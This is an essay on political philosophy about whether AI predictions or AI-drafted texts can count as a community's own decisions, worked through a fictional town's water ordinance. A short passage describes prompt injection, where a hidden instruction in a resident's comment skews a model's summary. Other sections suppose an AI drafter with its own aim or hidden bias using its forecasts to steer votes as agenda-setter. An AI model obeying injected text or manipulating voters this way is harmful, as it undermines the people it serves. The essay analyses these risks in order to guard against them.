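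Taken alone, this conclusion threatens elections as much as predictions, since the winner of an election also depends on the rule. Perhaps the best answer is that voting under rules people know in advance makes the decision, whether or not the result accurately reflects what people want. Signing a lease makes someone a tenant in much the same way. A landlord may know for certain on Thursday that Maria will sign on Friday, but she is not a tenant until she signs. Similarly, if the council set the charges that the residents would have voted for, the residents would still not have chosen them.

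Coherent extrapolated volition is open to the same objection, even though knowing more usually improves choices. A friend who can see that the diamond is in box B should tell the man, who can then choose that box himself. If the system correctly predicts that residents would reject the flat fee once they understood what it costs tenants, the town can publish that cost and hold the vote. Better information is a reason to replace the voters only if they cannot be informed in time.

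Residents can also check a vote by watching the count in the town hall, and those who lost can ask for a recount. Revel and Pénigaud add that voters decide how their preferences enter the total, with one vote each, whereas a language model assigns numbers to what people have written by a process they cannot follow. To fully check a prediction about all of Millford, the town would have to hold the referendum that the prediction was supposed to replace. It could instead compare the prediction with the choices of a random sample of 500 residents. A match would be good evidence that the system was accurate, but the other residents would still have done nothing to make the decision theirs.

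Replacing votes with predictions also raises the question of who answers for the result. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model cannot be accountable as an official can, because it can produce plausible reasons for almost any output and has no settled commitments that others can hold it to. They grant that people also invent reasons for what they have done, but officials, unlike models, are liable for misusing power. Voters, too, are responsible for what they choose. If a majority of residents vote for charges that bankrupt the waterworks, they have to accept that they did it. If a machine had only predicted their votes, each of them could truthfully deny having decided anything. The council would have to answer for using the machine, but the residents would have lost the link between choice and responsibility that Slater's account of authorization requires.

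Revel and Pénigaud also fear blind deference. Voters normally authorize a representative conditionally and can withdraw their support when they think the representative has done badly, but Revel and Pénigaud ask "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" Anyone who claimed to embody the people's will perfectly could also silence opponents in the name of a will those opponents supposedly shared. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want to keep a gap between what the people may want and what anyone says on their behalf.

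The danger seems greatest when a system predicts idealized choices. A resident can disprove a prediction that she will vote yes by voting no. But if the system predicts what she would want with perfect knowledge, its defenders can attribute any objection she makes to ignorance, so nothing she does would count against the prediction.

Revel and Pénigaud still see a use for these tools. They think a good AI summary of public opinion can show a community where it agrees and where it deeply disagrees. They compare such a summary to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route. It may inform a decision but should not bind anyone. Millford could ask a model to summarize every resident's comments before the council meets, as long as the council or the voters still had to decide.

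### The case for keeping language models out of formal decisions

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) review projects that use language models to summarize opinions, combine them, represent voters or guide discussions, and ask how well each use serves the purposes of democracy. One purpose is to let people with opposed interests live together. This requires giving the losers a reason to accept defeat, so the procedure has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting, with protection for minorities and basic rights, meets this standard, but they argue that language models do not and perhaps never will.

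Homeowners who lose a referendum by 5,200 votes to 4,800 know why they lost. If a model predicts that the tenants' proposal has more support, the homeowners cannot retrace its reasoning, and a second run might favor them. A resident could also tamper with the result by hiding an instruction to the model in a comment about water charges, which is known as prompt injection. Ballots are open to fraud too, but writing on one ballot cannot change how the others are counted. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a British deliberation experiment to study how prompt injection can amplify some opinions or suppress others, and how to resist it.

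Lazar and Manuali are also skeptical of the favorable experiments. Like jurors, the participants had little of their own at stake, and almost any democratic method would look good in those conditions. The abortion study dealt with a bitterly contested subject, but its participants knew their answers would not change the law. People might be harder to please, and more willing to cheat, if the slate were to become law.

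Some of Lazar and Manuali's objections would apply even to stand-ins that worked well. Stand-ins trained on an initial survey treat people's preferences as fixed, though surveying people again could reduce this problem. A deeper difficulty is that the people represented never meet anyone who disagrees with them. A tenant who hears a retired homeowner explain what a higher charge would do to her pension may come to want something different, and Lazar and Manuali think changing your mind in this way is valuable in itself. A perfect predictor could work out what the tenant would want after the conversation, but the tenant would still not have had it. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* develops a similar point by distinguishing between collecting preferences and forming citizens. Tocqueville thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to err on the law, but valued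 them because they taught people to take responsibility for their actions.

Lazar and Manuali list authorization among democratic values, but their objections to stand-ins that work well rest mainly on other values: the losers' reasons to accept the result, the benefits of taking part, and the quality of the decisions. Some of these objections would weaken if engineers made the systems secure and easy to inspect. The argument from autonomy would still apply, even to a machine that everyone could understand, because it depends on who made the decision.

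Lazar and Manuali see more promise for language models in informal public debate. Models could translate official documents, explain them in simpler terms or help people find reliable information. Mistakes there could still do harm, but no output would bind anyone just because a model had produced it.

### Crude votes, guessing politicians and appointed delegates

Supporters of prediction can point out that votes are crude and that many people never cast one. A ballot cannot record that a resident likes the new discount but thinks it should start at a lower income. A model that had talked with her for an hour could record this, and could also estimate the wishes of residents who had not voted for twenty years. If the only aim were an accurate account of what the public wants, this would be a very strong reply, and might even show that prediction works better than elections.

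Predicting votes does not answer the argument from autonomy, because a predicted vote gives information about what someone would choose without that person having chosen. Low turnout weakens a result's claim to be the community's own, but an election still gives residents who stay home the chance to vote, which a system that only predicts votes does not.

Politicians also decide by guessing what voters want, often badly. Lazar and Manuali concede that elected representatives frequently represent people poorly, and that AI agents could probably follow a voter's preferences more faithfully. If a councillor may vote for a reservoir because she thinks her constituents want it, it is hard to see what is wrong with using a machine that predicts their wishes more accurately.

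The councillor's right to vote on the reservoir comes from her election, and she would still have it if she misjudged public opinion or ignored it altogether. So the comparison supports giving councillors better predictions. It supports giving the machine their seats only if the machine also holds power on terms like theirs, with a limited commission that voters regularly renew or withdraw. The reply would then answer the argument from autonomy about as well as representative government does, but only because voters had authorized the machine, regardless of how accurate its predictions were.

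*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) probably offers the best reply. It describes a system in which every citizen would have an AI delegate that reads each bill and votes according to the citizen's views. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their delegates and could step in on any question. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who brings expertise and works on the client's behalf. If people may appoint a lawyer to settle a dispute or a friend to vote for them at a club meeting, it is not obvious why they may not appoint software.

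This reply does address autonomy, because appointing a delegate is a choice. Two towns might use identical software and get identical laws. In one, the council runs the software on residents' records and enacts whatever it predicts they would support. In the other, each resident appoints a delegate, instructs it and can dismiss it. Only the residents of the second town have authorized anyone to vote for them or, in Hobbes's terms, given a commission to do so.

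How much autonomy this preserves depends on what the residents do. If the town gave everyone a delegate that voted unless its owner objected, a resident who never opened the app would not have appointed anyone. If she told her delegate to "vote as I would" on everything, for life, she would be answerable for decisions she had not really made, like Slater's employer who gives the assistant blanket permission. A resident who told her delegate to support discounts for poor households, knowing that many neighbors were doing the same, would have a better claim to autonomy. She might be a joint author of the discount in Lovett and Zuehl's sense, though probably not of a law on pipe fittings that her delegate also supported.

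Lavi also recognizes that people could manipulate the delegates by feeding them false information, and that a digital system might expose how individuals vote. Somebody would also have to build the system and then give up power to it. Lavi calls this almost paradoxical, since people who work hard to gain power rarely want to hand it over. These are serious reasons to doubt that the scheme would work, but none shows that a freely appointed delegate could never act in its owner's name.

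A delegate could also recommend a vote and wait for its owner to confirm it. This would use some of the time the delegate was supposed to save, but the owner would make the choice. Fish and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for important decisions, so that "voters, not machines, have the final word". Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the machine's slate, and the community would adopt the slate only if those votes revealed no group that the slate had unfairly left out.

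## How a vote can adopt a text that a machine drafted

If a machine only recommends, the people who vote still decide. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the founders of states a role similar to the machine's in *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that finding the best rules for a nation would take "a superior intelligence" that knew every human passion without feeling any, and whose happiness did not depend on ours. In practice, nations had to rely on rare human lawgivers. Rousseau thought that whoever draws up the laws should have "no right of legislation", and he gave the example of Lycurgus, who resigned the throne before he gave his country its laws.

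Rousseau gives two reasons why the people must vote on laws that a lawgiver drafts. The first is that, under the compact that founds a society, only the general will can bind individuals. The second is that nobody can be sure a lawgiver's private will agrees with the general will until the people have voted freely on it. A machine that predicted votes perfectly would weaken the second reason but not the first.

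Rousseau's example is the decemvirs, the ten men who drew up early Rome's code of laws. They told the Romans that no proposal could become law without their consent, and urged them to be authors themselves of the laws that were to make them happy. By consenting, the Romans would become authors in Hobbes's sense, even though the decemvirs had written the laws.

Rousseau also thought, in this chapter, that ordinary people could not follow a great lawgiver's reasoning, so lawgivers had always credited their laws to the gods. But people who vote for a law because they believe a god wrote it have not judged the law. A town that adopted a draft because "the AI knows best" would be doing much the same.

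Slater proposes a similar division of labor for both systems he criticizes. The members of a legislature chosen by lot would explain their decisions to the public, which would then vote to ratify or reject them. An AI's drafts could go to a vote in the same way, as long as people could find out why the AI chose them over the alternatives.

### The Irish precedent

Slater's human example is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly's recommendation led to the 2018 referendum on abortion. Since 1983 the constitution had protected the right to life of the unborn, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen at random to resemble the electorate, with a judge as chair. After several weekends of hearings, the assembly recommended replacing the clause with one that let parliament legislate on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the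 recommendation, the government drafted an amendment, both houses passed it, and about 66% of voters approved it in May 2018.

Slater writes that the assembly set the question for the referendum. This slightly overstates the assembly's role, because elected politicians settled the wording. The voters authorized parliament to make an abortion law rather than adopting one themselves, but the government had published an outline of its bill before the vote, so people had a fair idea of what would follow.

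Ireland's experience shows that a public vote can adopt a change that a small unelected group started. It gives less support to putting an AI's draft directly on the ballot. The assembly's proposal went through a committee, two houses of parliament and a long campaign before the vote, and people could have stopped or changed it at each stage. An AI in the assembly's place would have been the first of several bodies to consider the matter.

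### How legislators adopt words they did not write

Legislatures routinely adopt texts written by other people. *I Voted for What?* (2019) observes that most legislators who vote on a bill did not write it, and that most do not read most bills, which are too long, complicated and numerous. They rely on summaries from staff and party leaders. Legal philosophers have long argued about what makes the resulting law the legislature's own act, mainly because courts want to know whose intention they are interpreting.

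The legal theorist Marcin Matczak explains that Joseph Raz and Jeremy Waldron both describe the lawmaker's intention as simply an intention to pass into law the text presented for approval. What each member takes the text to mean is secondary. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, Waldron compares a legislature to a voting machine and treats a statute as the output of a process instead of the choice of an agent. On this view, a machine's draft raises no difficulty, because Millford's councillors make the AI's ordinance law by voting for it with the intention that it become law.

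*The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* objects that such a law would have "at most the formal legitimacy" that comes from going through the procedure. If the legislature had no intentions about the law's substance, nothing would connect it to what the law says. A moral philosopher's rules could be excellent and still lack political legitimacy, and a vote that merely approved them would add little more than a formality. Slater would presumably agree, since he wants the content of important decisions to be attributable to the community.

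Richard Ekins offers a richer account in his 2012 book, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Like Lovett and Zuehl, he builds on Bratman's theory of joint intention. On his account, legislators share a standing intention to consider proposals and to treat as law any that wins the required votes. This intention applies to each bill that comes before them. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* quotes Ekins's summary that "legislative intent is what is proposed for legislative action". Passing a bill is therefore a joint act of all the members, including those who vote no and those who don't know what it contains. If a member later finds a clause she detests, she and her legislature have still enacted it.

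The proposal gives the joint act its content, so it seems not to matter who or what wrote the proposal. But Ekins also regards a statute as a reasoned plan for the common good. Most members need not know the plan's details, as long as somebody understands them. If an AI wrote a clause whose purpose no minister, official or member understood, it would be hard to argue that the legislature had chosen it for a reason.

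*Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (Tan 2024) argues that a legislature intends what a large enough share of its members intend. The many members who have not studied a bill usually intend it to do whatever the bill's experts intend. This deference works only if there are experts with intentions to defer to. "Texts do not appear from thin air," Tan writes, and someone had a reason for putting the words on the page.

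Australia's Migration Act says that one of its parts states the rules for a fair hearing exhaustively "in relation to the matters it deals with". In *Saeed*, the court found that this did not exclude other rules of natural justice. The government then amended a related section, and the minister told parliament that the act's requirements would now apply to all visa applications. Tan thinks the majority adopted that stated purpose. An AI could have written the same amendment, but if nobody had told parliament what it was for, the members would have had no stated purpose to adopt.

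This gap is fairly easy to close. Each machine draft could have a named member who sponsors it, studies it, and explains its purpose before the vote. The other members would then defer to a person who had a reason for proposing the words, even though no person wrote them.

A referendum raises the same issue on a larger scale. A Millford resident who votes no but pays the new charges without complaint has something like Ekins's standing intention, because she accepts that the majority's choice will bind everyone. Such acceptance is enough to make the charges the town's law. To be joint authors of the charges in Lovett and Zuehl's sense, voters must also intend something about the content of the charges. Residents who vote yes because they want a bigger discount for poor households adopt the discount in a much stronger sense than they adopt a clause about meter inspections that they never noticed.

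### If lobbyists may draft, why not an AI?

These theories suggest an argument from parity. Civil servants and lobbyists already draft laws, and a legislature makes those drafts its own by voting for them. If a vote can do this for a lobbyist's draft, it can do the same for an AI's. Anyone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference between the two drafts or conclude that most existing statutes were never the legislature's own.

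Some people might accept that bills are only weakly attributable to legislators who vote on them without reading them. Machine drafting would then extend a bad practice. The parity argument shows at most that AI drafts are no worse than the bills legislatures already pass, which is a low standard for important decisions.

Human drafters also shape policy. Tan recounts a composite of real cases from a survey of the lawyers who draft the British government's bills. A department asked for a law to stop unqualified people from becoming mechanics. The drafter replied that being a mechanic is not like belonging to a club, which people can be kept from joining, and advised licensing the work instead. The new wording left out dangerous repairs that people do without pay, and the department had to rewrite much of its policy. So influence on content cannot be what disqualifies an AI as a drafter.

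But the drafter in that case raised the problem with people who could decide what to do about it, and both sides understood the bill better afterwards. Legislators can also call officials before a committee, ask why clause 9 is there, and hold them to the answer. An AI can answer far more questions than any official, at any hour, but its answers may not reveal why it wrote the clause, and it has no career to lose if they are false. Human drafters can also mislead a committee, so the difference is one of degree, and making a sponsor accountable for the draft would reduce it.

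The number of places that share a drafter may matter more. Suppose that 500 towns each need a water ordinance, and that any draft has a 2% chance of containing a certain loophole. If 500 people draft independently, about ten towns will get the loophole, and they can find it by comparing their ordinances with the other 490. If every town uses the same model and the loophole comes from the model, there is a 98% chance that no town has it and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed ordinances is ten in both cases, but in the second no town can discover the mistake by looking at its neighbor's ordinance. Lobby groups already circulate model bills that several American states copy, so this danger did not begin with AI either. It would grow if a few companies supplied most of the world's AI drafters.

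Legislators also know roughly what a lobbyist is after. When a bankers' association offers a bill on banking, legislators can read it with suspicion. An AI might have a bias that its users do not know about, because of its training or its owner's instructions. How much that bias could matter depends on what a drafter can get past a vote.

### What a drafter can get from a yes-or-no vote

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this problem in 1978. The model describes bodies such as school boards, which propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. Whoever writes the proposal is called the agenda-setter.

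Suppose Millford is voting on its discount for poor households, which can be anything from 0% to 100% of the bill. Each voter has a favorite figure and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. The median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, wants 50%, while the drafter aims for 90%. If the voters reject the draft, the discount stays at its current 20%.

The median voter decides the result. In a choice between 20 and 79, for example, everyone whose favorite figure is above the midpoint, 49.5, prefers 79. This group is a majority because it includes the median voter and everyone whose favorite figure is higher than the median voter's.

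The existing discount is 30 points from what the median voter wants, so she will accept any draft less than 30 points away on the other side. A draft just under 80 can therefore pass. If the old ordinance expires and rejection would leave no discount, the alternative is 50 points from what she wants. A draft of 90, the drafter's target, is only 40 points away, so it passes. In general, when the fallback *q* is below 50, a draft passes if it lies between *q* and 100 − *q*.

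| Discount if the draft fails | Drafts that pass | Best result for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0 and 100 | 90 |
| 20 | Between 20 and 80 | Just under 80 |
| 45 | Between 45 and 55 | Just under 55 |
| 60 | Between 40 and 60 | 60, by proposing nothing |

The vote in this example is free and fair, the voters know what they want, and a majority prefers the draft to the alternative. But the worse the alternative is, the further the drafter can move the result from what the median voter wants. The residents authorize a discount of 79 and are responsible for it, but the figure reflects the drafter's aim much more than theirs.

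The drafter also has to know where the voters stand. Suppose it knows only that the median voter's favorite figure lies between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely, and the fallback is 20. A draft *x* of 60 or more passes with probability (100 − *x*)/40. If the drafter values every point of discount equally, its expected gain is

(*x* − 20) × (100 − *x*)/40.

This is highest at *x* = 60, where the draft is sure to pass and the gain is 40 points. A draft of 80 would pass only half the time, for an expected gain of 30. So a drafter that is unsure what voters will accept does best by proposing 60, while one that can predict it exactly gets almost 80. An AI that is good at forecasting public opinion would therefore be a more powerful agenda-setter, if it had an aim of its own or served someone who did.

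### Amendments, rivals and the fallback

The obvious remedy is to let voters change the draft. Suppose the AI proposes a discount of 79 at a town meeting where any resident may move an amendment, and the median voter prefers 50. One resident moves to change the figure to 60, and the amendment wins. Another moves to change it to 50, which also wins. Every later amendment fails because a majority prefers 50 to any other figure. The amended draft then beats the existing discount of 20, and it would also have beaten a fallback of 0. The town ends up at 50 regardless of the fallback or what the drafter wanted, and it can still use the rest of the AI's work.

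Amendments help only if a draft reaches the meeting. If the existing discount were 60, a drafter aiming for 90 would predict that residents would amend its draft to 50, so it would submit nothing. Residents therefore need some way to raise the subject themselves, such as a petition that forces a vote. Who could put a question to a vote also mattered in Ireland, where the assembly could recommend a referendum but only politicians could call one.

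Amending a long statute in a referendum is impractical, so rival drafts may be more useful there. If a second drafter wanted a discount of 10, each drafter would have to propose a number closer to 50 to beat the other. This competition helps voters only if the drafters want different discounts. Two copies of one model would probably both propose 79. The voting rule also matters. If voters choose among drafts of 30, 50 and 79 and the one with the most votes wins, the drafts of 30 and 50 could get 33% and 32% of the vote and 79 could win with 35%, although a majority prefers 50 to 79. Letting voters rank the drafts can avoid this.

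A town could also improve the fallback, as the third row of the table suggests. It could forbid ordinances that expire without a replacement, or provide that last year's terms continue, adjusted for inflation. But whoever chooses the fallback has some of the power that the drafter had, so the town should choose it before anyone knows which draft it will be the alternative to.

All this assumes that people disagree along one line. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ in two or more ways, majority voting usually has no stable outcome like 50, and someone who controls the order of votes can lead voters from almost any policy to any other. For example, suppose three neighborhoods of equal size vote on how to share a $90,000 surplus, each supporting whichever division gives it more.

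| Proposal | North | East | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | |
| First | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 | North and East vote yes |
| Second | $0 | $50,000 | $40,000 | East and South vote yes |
| Third | $10,000 | $0 | $80,000 | North and South vote yes |

Three majority votes turn an equal split into one that gives South nearly everything. North and East both prefer the equal split and would restore it in a fourth vote, but a chair who favored South would close the meeting before that vote. Open amendments therefore offer less protection when the chair decides their order and when voting ends.

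Tan reports several reasons to worry less about such cycles. They cannot arise when everyone's preferences fit on a single left-to-right scale, and some scholars think American roll-call votes are close enough to this. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that predictions of chaos fail in experiments with real people. Perhaps few human chairs can work out a chain of votes like South's, but an AI that knew the voters well could do so easily. It therefore seems sensible to fix the order of votes in advance or draw it by lot.

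No legislature can do without agenda-setters. Kenneth Shepsle complained that if a statute means what senior politicians intended, the result is "rule of seniority". Tan answers that somebody always has to narrow the options, and that parties narrow them for voters at elections. Tan is right, but parties have rivals, and voters can remove them. A drafting AI with no competitor, whose texts nobody could amend, would have much more power over the agenda than a party does.

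### A machine that redrafts

The best-known experiment with machine drafting includes repeated votes and criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The machine helps a small group, usually five people, agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

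1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model writes many possible group statements. A second predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.
3. The participants rank the statements that the machine gives them. The winner goes back to the group, and each participant privately criticizes it.
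4. The machine writes revised statements, and the participants rank those.
5. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a member of each of 75 groups served as mediator. These mediators were trained and were promised a bonus for every statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so it does not show how the machine would compare with a professional who could also revise. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

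Participants preferred the statement revised after their criticism to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it longer, so in a further test Tessler and colleagues gave the criticisms to one version of the machine but not to another. Participants ranked the first version's statements higher. Their criticisms had therefore changed the text in ways they valued, which a yes-or-no vote cannot do.

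Minorities seem to have gained from this. They made up 29% of a group on average, and in an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The groups also became less divided, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question growing by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups showed no similar change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

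The researchers repeated the process with a representative sample of 200 people from the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

In terms of the agenda-setter model, the participants had more control than referendum voters but less than residents at a town meeting. They could rank statements and object to them, but could not put their own wording on the ballot. They also did not choose the questions, which a language model generated and people then vetted. The machine was trained to win the group's approval, so the experiment tested a drafter with no incentive to push the result toward 90. If it had had such an incentive, the participants would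 still have depended on it to act on their criticisms.

Approving a statement is also easier than adopting a law. As Tessler and colleagues point out, people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. All five members of a Millford group could approve a statement that many residents favor a generous discount while others worry about its cost, but an ordinance has to specify the size of the discount. The machine also did not check facts, and the virtual assembly heard no experts, so ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement.

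Later work has examined whether the method is fair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) traces most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election. It notes that designers could change the rule for counting the predicted votes, for instance to give minorities more weight. But somebody has to choose that rule, and the predictions may be less accurate for people who do not write standard English. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested ordinary AI summaries of 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people who said they held a minority opinion less well than it represented everyone else. The summaries did not come from the Habermas Machine, but this result makes it risky to assume that the machine's good results in groups of five would carry over to a whole town.

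*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection to the machine's goal. Habermas did not think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus, so a system that searches for the most agreeable wording may work against the kind of discussion he valued. This matters less if a vote follows, because a majority can adopt an ordinance without pretending that everyone agrees. The objection would be more serious if the search for agreement removed the points the residents needed to decide.

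*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a more practical limit. AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. The Habermas Machine produced its statements within seconds. At that speed, Millford could redraft its water ordinance after every round of complaints, but residents would have time to read very few of the drafts.

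## What voters must understand for their vote to count as authorization

Residents could have a month to read a draft and still be unable to tell what it does or why anyone would want it. Slater thinks they could not then authorize the draft, even by voting for it. To be liable for a decision, they must understand some of its content, or at least be able to.

This is a problem for Landru if it is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The public could then vote on all of its policies without authorizing any of them. Slater concludes that a community needs explainable AI if it wants AI to write its laws. He thinks it is enough for some people to follow the explanation, because they can explain it to the others. In Millford, an accountant whom the neighbors trust with their tax returns might do this for half the town.

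Slater extends the point to organizations. If a university rejects an applicant because of an algorithm's score, and nobody there knowingly authorized the rejection, he doubts that the decision is really the university's.

His condition conflates two kinds of explanation. He says that the public needs the reasons why a policy is better than the alternatives, but he defines explainable AI as AI that explains how it reached its conclusions. Suppose Millford's AI proposed a 50% discount because that figure appeared often in its training data. This would explain how the AI reached the figure, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to vote for the discount.

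### The text, the reasons and the machine

Take an ordinance that halves the water bill of every household with an income below $30,000. A resident could try to understand three things about it:

1. the text and its effects, meaning who would pay what
2. the public reasons for it, such as the large share of their income that poor households spend on water
3. the process inside the machine that produced it.

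For a vote to authorize an ordinance drafted by an AI, voters must understand what the ordinance does. A tenant who votes for it believing that it lowers her bill, when it actually raises it, has not chosen what she gets. Voters also need some grasp of the public reasons for the ordinance, or their vote is little more than a signature on an unread form. But they do not seem to need to know how the AI arrived at its draft. Residents can read the ordinance, count the households that qualify for the discount, work out the cost and argue about whether it is fair without knowing anything about the drafter. Even if the best argument for the discount played no part in the AI's calculations, it is still a good argument, and residents who vote for the discount because of it have made it their own reason.

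An unexplained numerical rule, by contrast, can be published in full and still be impossible to judge. Suppose the ordinance multiplies each household's bill by a "need factor" between 0.4 and 1.6, which a model with two million numerical settings calculates from the household's records. Even if the town prints all two million settings in an appendix, nobody can judge the ordinance, because the model's calculation is part of the law.

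Publishing every household's factor would help residents see what they and their neighbors would pay in the first year. They still could not tell how losing a job or having a child would change what a household pays. Nor could anyone say why one house has a factor of 1.3 and the house next door 0.9, so residents would have nothing to debate. Ordinary laws also contain somewhat arbitrary numbers, such as a voting age of 18, but everyone knows what that number does and can argue for a higher or lower one.

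Forecasts are a harder case. The discount may be easy to understand, but the AI also predicts that the waterworks can afford it for twenty years, using a calculation that nobody in town can repeat. One answer is to judge the AI by its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Raz's account of authority allows this, because it requires people to be able to assess how well an authority has done, but not to understand its reasoning. Millford can compare last year's revenue forecast with the accounts, but it cannot wait twenty years to find out whether the longer forecast was right. Knowing how the AI works would then help voters judge whether the forecast is sound, though a second forecast by a different method might help just as much.

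Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rawls, for instance, requires rulers to justify their power with reasons that all citizens can follow. If a superintelligent AI governed for reasons no human could grasp, it would fail this test, and Rost thinks better institutions could not fix the problem.

If nobody could understand the best water tariff, a machine that only drafts proposals can instead propose the best one that people can understand. If the incomprehensible tariff would save each household $40 a year, a town that insists on authorizing its charges gives up that saving. This may be reasonable for a water bill, but the same choice would be much harder if an incomprehensible law would prevent an epidemic.

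### Duties of explanation

Under Lazar's publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to establish that those who govern them have the authority to do so and are using it properly. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions. They owe these explanations to the whole community, which authorized them, as well as to the people a particular decision affects.

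"Reasonably competent" sets a common standard, so officials do not have to adapt an explanation to each citizen's abilities. They also do not have to explain every decision in advance, as long as they can explain a decision when the community asks. They could explain a secret military system to elected representatives in private.

Lazar thinks the public needs to know which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether a trivial change would have altered the result, and which people were responsible, but not the technical details of a model's inner workings. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged their incomes over time, so someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every two weeks, including the weeks when they were out of work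 and entitled to help. Anyone who knows about this rule can see what is wrong with it without reading the code.

Lazar's argument about self-government is closer to Slater's. He thinks that if someone makes every decision by horoscope and does very well by luck, they are less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Likewise, he thinks a community governs itself less when it relies on a process it cannot understand, though he does not claim that it must understand everything.

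Lazar also insists that a decision needs an explanation of how it came about and who made it, not just a justification showing that it was permissible. If Millford's AI sets prices within enacted limits, it exercises power over households, and they need to know how it does so. If it only drafts an ordinance, the voters exercise the power, so they can ignore the machine's process. They most need a good justification for voting yes.

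Other philosophers derive a similar duty from the way officials apply the law. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on an argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman and co-authors, who hold that a public decision must rest on reasons that connect the facts of the case to democratically enacted rules, and that the people affected must have access to those reasons. Machine learning often fails to meet either requirement. Suppose the police fined the owner of a sports car because owners of such cars tend to speed. The statistics might be accurate, but they would not show that this driver had broken the limit. Beckman and co-authors are concerned with courts and agencies, so their argument applies more directly to an AI that sends out Millford's bills than to one that drafts its ordinance. They accept opaque tools provided that the decision to introduce them is itself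 public and based on reasons, and that people who appeal get an answer from a human.

Abiri, too, accepts substitutes for explanation where nobody can explain each output. An agency could publish stable principles for its system, send people short letters giving reasons, and let them ask for a review. But he defines legitimacy as the public's belief that power is rightful, which is closer to acceptance than to authorization. A clear and courteous letter could produce that belief even if the reasons in it played no part in the decision.

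One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have good reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. Government often lacks all of these. No trial can show whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. But some laws can be tested like drugs. Millford could try a new tariff in two neighborhoods for a year and see whether leaks and unpaid bills fell. If they did, voters would have a reason to vote for the tariff even if nobody knew why it worked.

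### What citizens must be able to check for themselves

Slater lets voters depend on experts to explain a policy, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that every citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special technical knowledge. The case concerned voting machines used in some districts in the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the national parliament. The machines recorded votes only in electronic memory. They could print the totals, but nobody could compare those with what voters had chosen.

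The interior ministry argued that this stretched the principle of public elections too far, and that official tests and secure storage made the machines safe. The court replied that such measures could not replace checks by citizens. Publishing the source code would not be enough either, since only specialists could evaluate it. But the court did not ban electronic voting. A machine that also printed a paper record, which the voter could inspect and officials could later recount, would have met the standard. The court let the election result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with (Federal Constitutional Court, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional*, 2009).

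The judgment is compatible with Slater's view because the court was protecting the act by which citizens transfer power to their representatives. It did not say that citizens must understand every law those representatives pass. A Millford resident could therefore rely on the accountant to explain the new tariff, as long as she could check for herself that the residents' votes decided whether to adopt it.

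A practical reason for treating the two steps differently is that a voter may notice that a bad explanation makes no sense, or hear a better one from somebody else, but she won't notice if a machine silently changes her vote. The court also worried that a single software error could affect every machine that ran the program. Explanations have this weakness too if all the people who explain a law rely on the same AI.

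### Voters know little about human laws

The behavior of actual voters may be the strongest evidence against Slater's condition. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that most people know little about policy and vote out of loyalty to a party or social group, and that voters punish governments for events no government controls. Their most famous example is the 1916 shark attacks in New Jersey, after which Woodrow Wilson appeared to lose votes in the beach counties. Other political scientists dispute the shark finding, but few dispute that most voters know little about policy. If such voters can authorize laws written by humans, it is hard to see why they could not authorize Landru's.

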